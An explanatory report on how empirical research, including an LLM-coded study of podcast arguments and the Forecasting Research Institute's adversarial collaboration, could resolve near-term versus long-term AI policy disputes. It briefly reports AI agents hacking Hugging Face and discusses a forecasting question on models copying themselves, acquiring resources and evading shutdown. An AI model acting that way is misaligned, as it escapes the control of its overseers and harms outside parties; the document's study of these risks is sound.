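# Empirical research that could resolve disagreements over which AI policy issues to prioritise

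## What near-term and long-term advocates disagree about

AI policy is the laws, standards, budgets and research programmes that governments and other institutions use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. People who work on it disagree about which problems should come first. Near-term advocates would start with harms from AI systems already in use, such as biased hiring software, fraud and lost jobs. Long-term advocates would start with dangers from much more capable AI, such as systems that help people make weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, or that humans can no longer control.

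Four terms recur in this debate. A general-purpose model is a single AI system that can do many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. An AI agent is software, usually built on such a model, that carries out a task over many steps without a person supervising each one. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects.

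### Limited time, staff, money and attention

The order of priorities matters because lawmakers cannot deal with everything at once. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, the US House of Representatives had one working week left before it broke for the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Congress that convenes in January 2027 will have more time but also more issues to consider. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists data centres, the safety of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at any given time), cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security.

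Some of the choices on that list set one priority against another, such as whether federal law should override state law. Much of the existing US regulation of AI comes from the states, and WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) describes House Republican leaders backing broad bans on it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require developers of the most capable models to undergo independent audits and report incidents. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that one of its two lead authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only state AI laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. A wider override could give long-term advocates a federal law on frontier models but remove protections that near-term advocates already have.

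Congress also has to choose which AI bills get floor time. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal back two with very different targets. Their GUARD Act would bar companies from offering minors AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before release. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) judged in April that the GUARD Act was the most likely of that year's AI bills to become law.

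AI policy issues also compete for the time of the people who would carry out the laws. Crowell & Moring describe one proposal under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, would lead the testing of AI models, and another under which it would write security standards for AI agents. Staff assigned to either job would have less time for other work, such as developing methods for detecting discrimination in lending software.

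Research funders and news editors also choose which AI issues to prioritise, though less visibly. In September Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Coxon's posts have had more than 100 million views. Near-term advocates often say that such warnings distract from present harms, a claim researchers can test.

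### The case for starting with present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, sets out the near-term case in full in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The organisation says it takes long-term risks seriously, but it rejects treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, as the sole focus. It argues that leading figures in AI talk as if AGI were bound to arrive, which narrows the debate to how to make it safe and gives citizens no chance to ask which AI systems they want, who should build them and under what constraints.

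Loi and colleagues direct much of their criticism at longtermism, the philosophical idea that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. They object above all to how longtermists compare options by expected value, which means multiplying how good or bad an outcome is by its probability. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of deciding whether an almost unlimited number of future people ever live. The product is larger than any benefit to people alive today, so human rights no longer affect the comparison. Loi and colleagues argue that the 1% is a personal judgement about an event without precedent, unlike the odds of a coin flip, which anyone can check by repeated trials. They add that expected value has no good way to account for dignity or basic rights, which on many moral views no gain elsewhere can outweigh.

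They also suspect that this way of reasoning favours dangers with short, easily modelled causal chains. As a counter-example, they describe a slow route to catastrophe in which rights violations weaken democracies, the weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and nobody can then deal with an existential threat. They concede that only empirical research could show how common and how serious this bias is. Their own programme includes assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights, testing how chatbots handle elections, and investigating data centres and the working conditions of the people who train AI.

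In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, accuses company leaders of advertising superintelligence "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", and of lobbying to police themselves so that they escape liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, the process by which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. According to the summary of her CNN interview in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, talk of superintelligence pushes aside algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and the concentration of power in a few companies. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, saying that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else.

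Suspicion about a company's motives is a good reason to check its warnings and to keep it from drafting the rules, but it is weak evidence about whether the warnings are true, since a company can profit from an accurate warning. Many people outside the companies also share the worry. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

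### The case for starting with more capable AI

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement of what many long-term advocates fear. The companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the technical or diplomatic tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories do not call for a pause, but they ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

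In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides the underlying belief into three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI (recursive self-improvement). The second is that this will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams doubts that change will be this fast or this large, but he agrees with the direction of the claims. He thinks that sceptics like himself have no decisive argument against them and should take that into account in collective decisions.

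One long-term advocate, Evan Hubinger, a research lead at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Hubinger also considers the risk from present models low, so the estimate is about systems that do not exist yet. For some politicians, a risk that large decides what to prioritise. Representative Yassamin Ansari, in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, calls reining in the frontier labs the "top priority in Congress".

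Only part of AlgorithmWatch's criticism applies to an argument based on Hubinger's figure. More than eight billion people are alive today, so a 10% chance that all of them die is an expected loss of over 800 million lives, even without counting future generations. Someone can therefore be a long-term advocate without being a longtermist, and the objection about unlimited future people does not apply to them. The objection about probabilities still does, because Hubinger's 10% is the kind of personal judgement that Loi and colleagues distrust. Much of the dispute is about how much weight such a number should carry.

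### Four dimensions under two labels

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed other writers' definitions of near-term and long-term AI issues and found them inconsistent, sometimes within a single source. For example, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by when they arise but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that the labels combine four dimensions: how capable the AI systems are, how far into the future their impacts reach, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme they are. Each dimension is a spectrum, and an issue can be near-term on one and long-term on another.

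Job loss makes a good example, because people on both sides worry about it.

| Dimension | Job loss at the "near-term" end | Job loss at the "long-term" end |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's models take over some tasks of translators, call-centre staff or programmers | Much more advanced systems do nearly all paid work |
| Impacts | A worker loses a job this year | Whole careers close, and the resulting inequality lasts for generations |
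| Certainty | An employer states that AI replaced a team | Economists guess at an economy with little human labour |
| Extremity | One firm or one occupation | Most of the workforce |

If companies stop hiring junior staff because current models do the junior work, calling this a "near-term issue" describes the capabilities involved but not the whole problem. The impacts may be long-term, since people who never get a first job may never catch up. They are also moderately certain, and could be very large without threatening anyone's survival.

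Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected the lasting effects of current AI systems, and they placed most of their own work in this area. Their examples are unjust algorithms that permanently entrench inequality, and data-intensive products that gradually change people's expectations of privacy.

The labels have also led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that superintelligent AI was no threat to humanity, because experts did not expect it any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticising, had never assumed that it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides differed over how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already. They suspect that a central cause of the split between near-term and long-term advocates is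 a tension between certainty and extremity, since the problems people understand best are seldom the ones with the most extreme possible consequences.

### Why the labels now mislead

Etzioni's argument depended on the danger being distant, and many long-term advocates no longer think it is. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom OpenAI appointed to its nonprofit board in September 2026, told Ghaffary that he sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come within the next few years. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that an Anthropic co-founder thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as soon as 2027. Other forecasters have also moved their dates closer.

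Near-term advocates often care about the distant future too. Loi and colleagues want today's decisions to create lasting institutions that can handle whatever happens later. Some people who doubt that superintelligence is imminent still think AI is important. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, compare it to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

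The two groups, then, no longer differ over timing, but they still differ over capabilities, certainty and extremity. A near-term advocate would prioritise existing systems and harms that investigators can document, while a long-term advocate would prioritise systems that may exist soon and harms that could be irreversible. Some cases are still hard to classify. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. The systems existed and the harm had already happened, but an agent breaking into outside computers is close to what long-term advocates have been warning about. WLRN reported that two members of the House, a Democrat and a Republican, cited the incident when they announced a bill on rogue agents.

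### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

Some people refuse to choose between near-term and long-term issues. In *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (The Progressive, 2026), a group of social-justice activists argues that the threat from AI is not separate from war, inequality or authoritarianism, because AI could accelerate all of them. They want a moratorium on new facilities for training the largest models until enforceable standards exist for safety, environmental protection and transparency.

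Stix and Maas (2021) had earlier proposed a theory of how such alliances can work in *Bridging the Gap*. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a policy without reconciling their reasons for it. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying disagreement seems intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one of their successes.

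They proposed four areas in which near-term and long-term advocates could cooperate:

- norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse
- regulation of military AI
- protection of public debate from disinformation
- limits on the use of AI to shape what citizens see and think

Near-term and long-term advocates could support the same law for different reasons. A near-term advocate would object to surveillance and manipulation by companies today, while a long-term advocate might fear that one generation could use such tools to lock in its values indefinitely.

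According to Crowell & Moring, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in 2026. Complaints that year were mainly about environmental harm and electricity bills. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned against a local data centre and also called for a pause in AI development.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement that leaves out the reasons behind it can break down without warning when AI changes, because nobody has established its limits. It can also be reduced to vague principles, such as a promise of "responsible" development, that commit nobody to anything. They regard such an agreement as a stopgap and warn that adopting one too early could cut short a debate that might have led both groups to a better policy.

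Loi and colleagues are more pessimistic, finding the two perspectives "structurally at odds" as long as one side's method gives overwhelming weight to preventing extinction, however unlikely extinction is. Their claim doesn't hold for every joint project, because groups can support the same bill without sharing a method. It is more convincing when the two groups want different things from the same budget or legislative time. A policy that both could accept does not help then, and somebody has to decide which problem is more serious, more likely or easier to reduce.

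## Which parts of the disagreement are about facts

Whether one AI problem is more likely than another, or easier to reduce, is a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it yet. Whether it is more serious depends partly on values. Research could bring near-term and long-term advocates closer together if they disagree mainly about facts, but if they disagree mainly about values, they could read all the same research and still favour different priorities.

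### Five kinds of premise

A premise is a statement that an argument relies on to reach its conclusion. Take the conclusion that Congress should deal with biased hiring software before any other AI issue. An advocate could support it with five kinds of premise:

- a current fact: many employers already screen applicants with AI
- a forecast: most employers will do so within five years
- a cause: the software leads employers to reject more qualified applicants from minority groups than human recruiters would
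- a definition: rejecting them at a higher rate counts as discrimination, even if nobody intended it
- a value: governments should put right today's wrongs before they guard against possible future ones

A survey of employers could settle the question of current fact. Researchers can fully settle the forecast only by waiting, although past trends give some guidance sooner. They could test the causal claim by giving the same applications to the software and to human recruiters and comparing the choices. No measurement can settle the definition, but people can agree on what a word means, or stop using it and describe what they object to. Disputes about values call for argument, bargaining or a vote.

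Most people seem to distinguish disputes about causes from disputes about values. In *Decoding cultural conflicts*, Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023) asked participants to read about two fictional managers who disagreed about a proposal, such as opening a daycare centre at work. Some read that the managers disagreed about whether the centre would help parents, others that they disagreed about whether the company had a duty to help. Participants expected the value dispute to be harder to resolve, and they suggested research or statistics as a remedy only for purely causal disputes. These are guesses about fictional managers, so they don't show that research resolves causal disputes.

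### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to measure how often each kind of premise underlies disagreements about AI. They used transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose host conducts two- or three-hour interviews with AI researchers, executives and critics. The 2025 version of the study covered 463 episodes. A revision in September 2026 added later episodes and covers 1,943 conclusions that guests drew about AI.

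Language models did nearly all of the coding. In the 2025 version, one model split each transcript into single-theme sections. Two others separately summarised what the guest said about AI, and the first model merged their summaries. The same three models then turned the summaries into reasoning chains, each with a conclusion, its premises and the links between them. They labelled every premise as one of the five kinds and marked whether the guest had stated it. They could add an unstated premise only where the argument needed it.

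The models also sorted the conclusions by topic and attitude, then compared each optimistic conclusion on a topic with each pessimistic one. On existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers could classify the disagreement in 7,477 of the resulting pairs.

When two arguments conflict at several points, some conflicts may follow from others. A "root" disagreement is one that does not depend on any other conflict between the same two arguments. For example, the models compared the arguments of the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses extinction fears, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction. The two forecast very different futures, but the models did not count this as a root disagreement because they traced it to a causal question, whether the story of an AI escaping human control is coherent. The models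 also identified a second root disagreement, over whether arguments about extinction can be tested at all.

The table gives the average share of roots of each kind. The figures in brackets are the shares expected if roots fell at random among the premises of each pair.

| Kind of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% (29%) | 37.8% (29%) | 42.3% (24%) |
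| Forecast | 25.7% (11%) | 47.8% (19%) | 10.7% (12%) |
| Current fact | 19.0% (39%) | 7.5% (34%) | 6.9% (34%) |
| Value | 11.1% (17%) | 6.7% (16%) | 29.6% (26%) |
| Definition | 4.0% (5%) | 0.2% (2%) | 10.4% (4%) |

About 85% of the root disagreements about existential risk, and 93% of those about jobs, concerned causes, forecasts or current facts. Guests cited many current facts in both debates but seldom disagreed about them. Values were at the root of disagreements less often than chance would predict.

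In the companionship debate, about chatbots and robots as friends or partners, the shares for values and definitions were both above the random baseline, but neither difference was statistically significant. The value share was 4 points above the baseline, with a 95% interval from 9 points below to 17 above. Truong and colleagues had only 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions. They calculated the intervals by resampling those conclusions, because each one appears in many pairs.

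Still, one disagreement about AI companionship is about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a chatbot company, told Fridman that 80% of conversations with its chatbot made users feel better straight away. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman prefers real human contact and is uneasy about AI replacing it. His argument does not challenge that kind of figure, so better measurements of users' moods would not address his concern.

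Arguments about existential risk divide over three questions: how quickly AI could become powerful enough to be decisive, whether engineers can control its goals and behaviour, and whether the danger comes from people misusing AI or from AI acting on its own. On the last question, four guests came close to the near-term position, arguing that the real risk is AI worsening fraud, bias and inequality, and that catastrophe from AGI is speculative or far away.

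### Altman and Dalio on jobs

Truong and colleagues compare Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater. The comparison shows how the method works and where it is fragile.

Altman makes the historical claim that every technological revolution destroys some jobs, improves others and creates new ones. He forecasts that AI will do the same and make both society and individuals much richer. He also makes the value judgment that moving people from worse jobs to better ones is desirable, and concludes that the change is no cause for concern.

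Dalio agrees that automation is good on average, but says it displaces workers and widens gaps in wealth and opportunity, and he expects it to speed up. The models supplied three unstated premises: the gaps will not close without deliberate policy, they threaten social stability, and a change that harms many people calls for an emergency response even if it benefits the average person. Dalio concludes that governments should treat the matter as an emergency and make a serious plan.

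Both men expect jobs to disappear, so that is not what divides them. The models found four clashes and classified all of them as roots:

1. whether the gains will spread widely or go to a few (cause)
2. whether the job market will recover by itself or need intervention (cause)
3. whether the transition is desirable or seriously harmful (value)
4. whether a change that is good on average still demands urgent action for the people it hurts (value)

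Economists can gather evidence on the first two by tracking wages, wealth and what happens to displaced workers. Suppose they found that nine in ten displaced workers had jobs as good as their old ones within three years. Altman could say that the market had recovered, while Dalio could reply that the remaining tenth are the people he means. They would agree on the facts but still disagree about what the country owes that tenth.

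Three of the four clashes depend on a premise that the models inferred and Dalio never stated. The inferences are reasonable, since someone who calls for an emergency plan presumably thinks the problem won't fix itself. The two men were also not answering each other. Their interviews are more than 300 episodes apart, and Dalio was talking about automation in general, some years before Altman discussed the AI of his own day.

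### How far to trust the percentages

Truong and colleagues studied podcast guests, not policy advocates. In the 2025 version, academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of the guests who discussed AI risk, and men about 88%. Near-term advocates' usual subjects came up less often than existential risk. In the revision, the models attached the topic of bias and discrimination to conclusions 50 times, compared with 209 times for existential risk. Truong and colleagues accept that the guests are not a random sample, but reply that they are influential and shape public opinion. That is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't show that campaigners and legislators argue in the same way.

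A larger problem is that the study compares optimists and pessimists about the same risk, which can show why people disagree about how large that risk is. But a near-term advocate may be pessimistic about jobs and discrimination and optimistic about extinction, while a long-term advocate may worry about all three but put extinction first. The study has no pairs who agree about two risks but disagree about which deserves more of a limited budget, and values would matter most in that kind of disagreement.

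Written policy arguments differ over both facts and values. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, two teams jointly set out their differences. The AI 2027 team expects AI to transform the world radically within the next decade, while the AI as Normal Technology team expects gradual economic growth. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 side calls its biggest disagreement "paradigmatic", but the disagreement it describes is over a forecast that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and soon surpass whatever limits sceptics have in mind. This fits the podcast results. AlgorithmWatch's case fits less well, because its objection about dignity and basic rights is about values.

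Relying on language models to do the coding is also risky. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that when researchers use models to label texts and then run statistics on the labels, they have on average about a one-in-three chance of reaching a wrong conclusion, even with the best models. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65%, with some models, for classifying ideology or framing. Sorting premises into causes and values is probably more like classifying ideology or framing.

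Truong and colleagues' main defence is to use several models and report how often they agree. On existential risk, two models working independently found the same conflict 74% of the time, and 60% of the time they also located it in the same premises. When they matched, they gave the conflict the same type 85% of the time. People also checked 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196. That is reassuring about the extraction, but the percentages also depend on which clashes the models found and which they called roots.

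On existential risk, the shares for causes, forecasts and current facts moved by less than four points between the 2025 and 2026 versions of the study, but values rose from 1.2% to 11.1% and definitions fell from 17.3% to 4.0%. The revision allowed several roots per pair instead of one and used a larger set of arguments. In both versions most roots are not about values, but the exact share for values should carry little weight.

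There is also a known bias towards attributing disagreements to differing beliefs about causes. When Koçak and colleagues told participants only that two managers disagreed, the participants favoured a causal explanation over a value-based one, by 3.94 to 3.50 on a five-point scale. Truong and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that language models also tend to attribute too many disputes to causal beliefs. This could have inflated the causal category, which was the largest in two of the three debates.

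The labels are also a weak guide to whether research could settle a dispute. In an example from the 2025 version, Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, thinks that designers can control AI's behaviour, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks that controlling superintelligence is impossible. The models labelled this root a disagreement about current fact because each man asserted his view without arguing for it, but nobody can check it the way they could check how many firms use AI. Truong and colleagues thought that research could test only a few of the existential-risk questions directly. They thought it could narrow the range of answers on others, such as whether safeguards would work, but would contribute little on whether the danger is inherent in advanced AI. They considered the jobs debate easier to resolve.

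Finally, speakers may keep value conflicts to themselves. An executive may find it easier to say that a risk is small than that it is worth taking for the benefits. In the 2025 version, guests left more than 90% of value premises unsaid. Truong and colleagues read this as a sign that speakers think those values are obvious or uncontroversial. They also say that their method requires speakers only to be coherent, not sincere, because the models can fill in whatever a coherent argument leaves out. The method does find value conflicts, as it did with Altman and Dalio.

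This answers only part of the objection. If the executive says there is no need to worry because safeguards will work, the argument is already coherent and the models have nothing to fill in. The executive might also accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for faster medical progress, but no transcript would reveal that. The study is good evidence about the arguments people make in public, but weaker evidence about what would change their minds. Testing that requires asking people directly, as forecasters on both sides of the AI-risk debate have begun to do together.

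### What people can still dispute when they agree on the facts

Two officials might agree on every fact about two programmes that cost the same. The first would certainly save the lives of 5,000 poor patients whom faulty medical software would otherwise kill. The second would fund research that lowers the chance of human extinction in the next decade by one in a million. With just over eight billion people alive, its expected benefit is about 8,000 lives.

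An official who counts every life equally and goes by expected value would choose the second. But there are at least three reasonable ways to disagree about the values involved:

- **The worst-off today.** Some people think that helping those who are already badly off matters more than giving the same help to others. If a life saved among poor patients counts double, the first programme scores 10,000 and wins.
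- **Future people.** If humanity survives, many more people will be born. Counting 100 billion of them alongside those now alive raises the second programme's expected benefit to about 108,000 lives.
- **Small chances of vast harm.** There is a 999,999 in a million chance that the second programme makes no difference to whether humanity survives. One official may accept those odds because the stakes are so high, while another may think it wrong to let patients die for such a long shot.

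No study could say which official is right, because they already agree on what each programme would do.

Better evidence could still settle the choice between the programmes, even if people continued to disagree about values. If the research lowered the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, the expected benefit would be eight million lives, and giving double weight to poor patients would no longer change the ranking. If it lowered the chance by only one in a billion, the first programme would rank higher even if the 100 billion future people were counted. Nobody can measure such a reduction, so advocates have to use their own estimates.

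AlgorithmWatch's objection about basic rights would survive even very precise estimates, if one of the programmes violated those rights.

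## Finding the questions whose answers would change minds

People who share the same values can rank AI problems differently because they put different odds on a catastrophe. Nobody can check those odds in advance, but researchers can look for questions that will have an answer within a few years and work out which answers would change people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, compares such questions using two measures, defined in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. Value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to shrink the gap between two people's forecasts.

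### Value of information

Suppose a person puts the probability of a catastrophe at p. Some other question will turn out yes or no, and the person thinks a yes has probability c. After a yes they would move to p_yes, and after a no to p_no. These numbers have to fit together:

p = c × p_yes + (1 − c) × p_no

A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make after learning the answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If that average were higher than today's forecast, they would already have a reason to raise today's. FRI could therefore ask participants for their current forecast (p), the probability that the answer is yes (c) and their forecast if it is yes (p_yes), then calculate their forecast if it is no (p_no).

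FRI then needs a way to say how far apart two forecasts are. It uses the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. If a new forecast q is the right one, the average gain in log score from moving to it from p is:

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of information is the average gain over the two possible answers:

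VOI = c × D(p_yes, p) + (1 − c) × D(p_no, p)

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure, in base 10, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, and many of their forecasters gave very low probabilities.

A question scores well when the person is unsure of the answer and would change their view a lot after learning it. A question about an alarming event that they consider almost impossible scores badly, however much the event would change their view. FRI calls such events red flags and lists them separately.

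The score's maximum is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. This maximum is about 0.24 for someone who puts the probability at 25%, but about 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly sure that it won't happen. FRI therefore also reports each score as a percentage of the person's maximum.

### Value of discrimination

To measure the gap between two forecasters, FRI works out what each would gain in log score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right, and adds the two gains:

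G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

The value of discrimination is today's gap minus the gap the two people should expect once they know the answer:

VOD = G(now) − [m × G(after a yes) + (1 − m) × G(after a no)]

Here m is a compromise between their two estimates of the probability of a yes. FRI converts both estimates to odds, multiplies them and takes the square root. If one person says 50% (odds of 1) and the other says 10% (odds of 1/9), m is 25% (odds of 1/3).

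FRI calls a question a convergent crux if the result is positive, meaning the answer should bring the two closer together, and a divergent crux if it is negative, meaning the answer should drive them further apart. Divergence happens when the two interpret the answer differently, or when only one of them thinks it matters.

### Two advisers and one test

Suppose adviser A puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and adviser B puts it at 1%. A laboratory is about to test whether AI models have a particular dangerous ability. A thinks there is a 50% chance the test will find it, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 30% if it does or lower it to 10% if it doesn't. B thinks there is a 10% chance the test will find it, and would move to 5.5% if it does or 0.5% if it doesn't.

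Suppose two people advise a regulator with one spare year of staff time. They agree that spending the year on present harms is worth 20 units, and that spending it on preventing catastrophe is worth 1,000 units times the probability of catastrophe, as it would be if the work removed a fixed share of whatever risk there is. The two options are equally good at a probability of 2%, so each adviser should recommend catastrophe work if they think the probability is higher than that, and work on present harms if they think it is lower.

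| | Before the test | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| B's probability | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19 | 24.5 | 9.5 |
| Gap on FRI's logarithmic measure | 0.265 | 0.212 | 0.128 |
| Value of catastrophe work to A | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Value of catastrophe work to B | 10 | 55 | 5 |
| A chooses | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
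| B chooses | Present harms | Catastrophe | Present harms |

The value of information is 0.014 for A (6.5% of A's maximum) and 0.0028 for B (11.4% of B's maximum). The value of discrimination is 0.116, or 44% of their present disagreement. In FRI's own study, the best question would remove less than 6% of the disagreement between the median pair of forecasters.

But the gap between their forecasts is a poor guide to whether they will agree about what to do. If the answer is yes, the gap widens in percentage points, yet both forecasts are above 2% and both people would put the staff on catastrophe. If the answer is no, the gap halves, but they still disagree about where to put the staff. Someone who had to write the regulator's work plan would therefore hope for a yes, even though a no would bring the forecasts closer together.

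Economists usually define the value of information by its effect on decisions, so the test has no value for A's own choice, because A would choose catastrophe work whatever the result. For B it is worth 3.5 units, because there is a one-in-ten chance that B would switch from work worth 20 units to work worth 55. If B controls the staff, A has a much stronger reason to want the test. A sees a 50% chance that the result will move B from work worth 20 units to work that A would then value at 300, an expected gain of 140.

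The ranking also depends on the value assigned to work on present harms. If that work were worth 150 units, the two options would be equal at a 15% chance of catastrophe. B would never switch and A would switch after a no, so a no would now make them agree. A study of present harms that raised the value of that work to 250 units would also change A's mind, even if A still believed in a 20% chance of catastrophe.

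### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In April and May 2023, FRI tried its measures on 22 forecasters in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work out together what evidence should change their minds. Eleven were "skeptics", who had earlier put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two were subject experts. The other 11 were "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. FRI expected them to put the chance above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

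The central forecasting question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and propose questions that might resolve their disagreement.

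Both groups' forecasts barely moved. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of those six gave policy developments as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react, so the sceptics' arguments may have had little to do with the drop.

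In a closing survey, both groups could give the other side's best arguments in much the form that side used, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the stalemate. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong in a short time and that killing everyone is very hard. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments without real examples. The concerned group thought that survival also requires many things to go right. They thought nobody knew how to make very capable AI reliably pursue human aims, and expected commercial pressure to make companies careless.

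Academics who try this format seldom change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often learned more about when each theory held. One said that people "just open [their minds] a little wider". All 29 came from projects that were published or close to publication, so collaborations that collapsed could have had worse results.

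### Strong and weak questions

FRI and its participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, almost all of which resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. FRI then calculated the value of discrimination for all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

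The table shows a few of the questions. The last column gives the share of the disagreement that the answer should remove for the median pair. A minus sign means the disagreement should grow.

| By 2030 | Median chance, concerned | Median chance, sceptics | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.35% |
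| The computing power needed for top performance in a major AI field falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.43% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0.09% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | −0.03% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | −10.33% |

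The strongest convergent question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that the best models could do all three things in the table's top row. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Counting both the ten-minute and one-hour versions, this was the most convergent question for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next question was the most convergent for seven.

For this question, the median pair was a sceptic whom FRI calls Blake, whose forecast was 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael, whose forecast was 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer were yes, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake to only 0.22%, widening the gap. If it were no, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. Blake thought a yes 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which FRI's method combines into about 22%. On the logarithmic measure, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%.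 Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap and get a reduction of about 1.2 points. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities instead gives a reduction of about 1.0 points.

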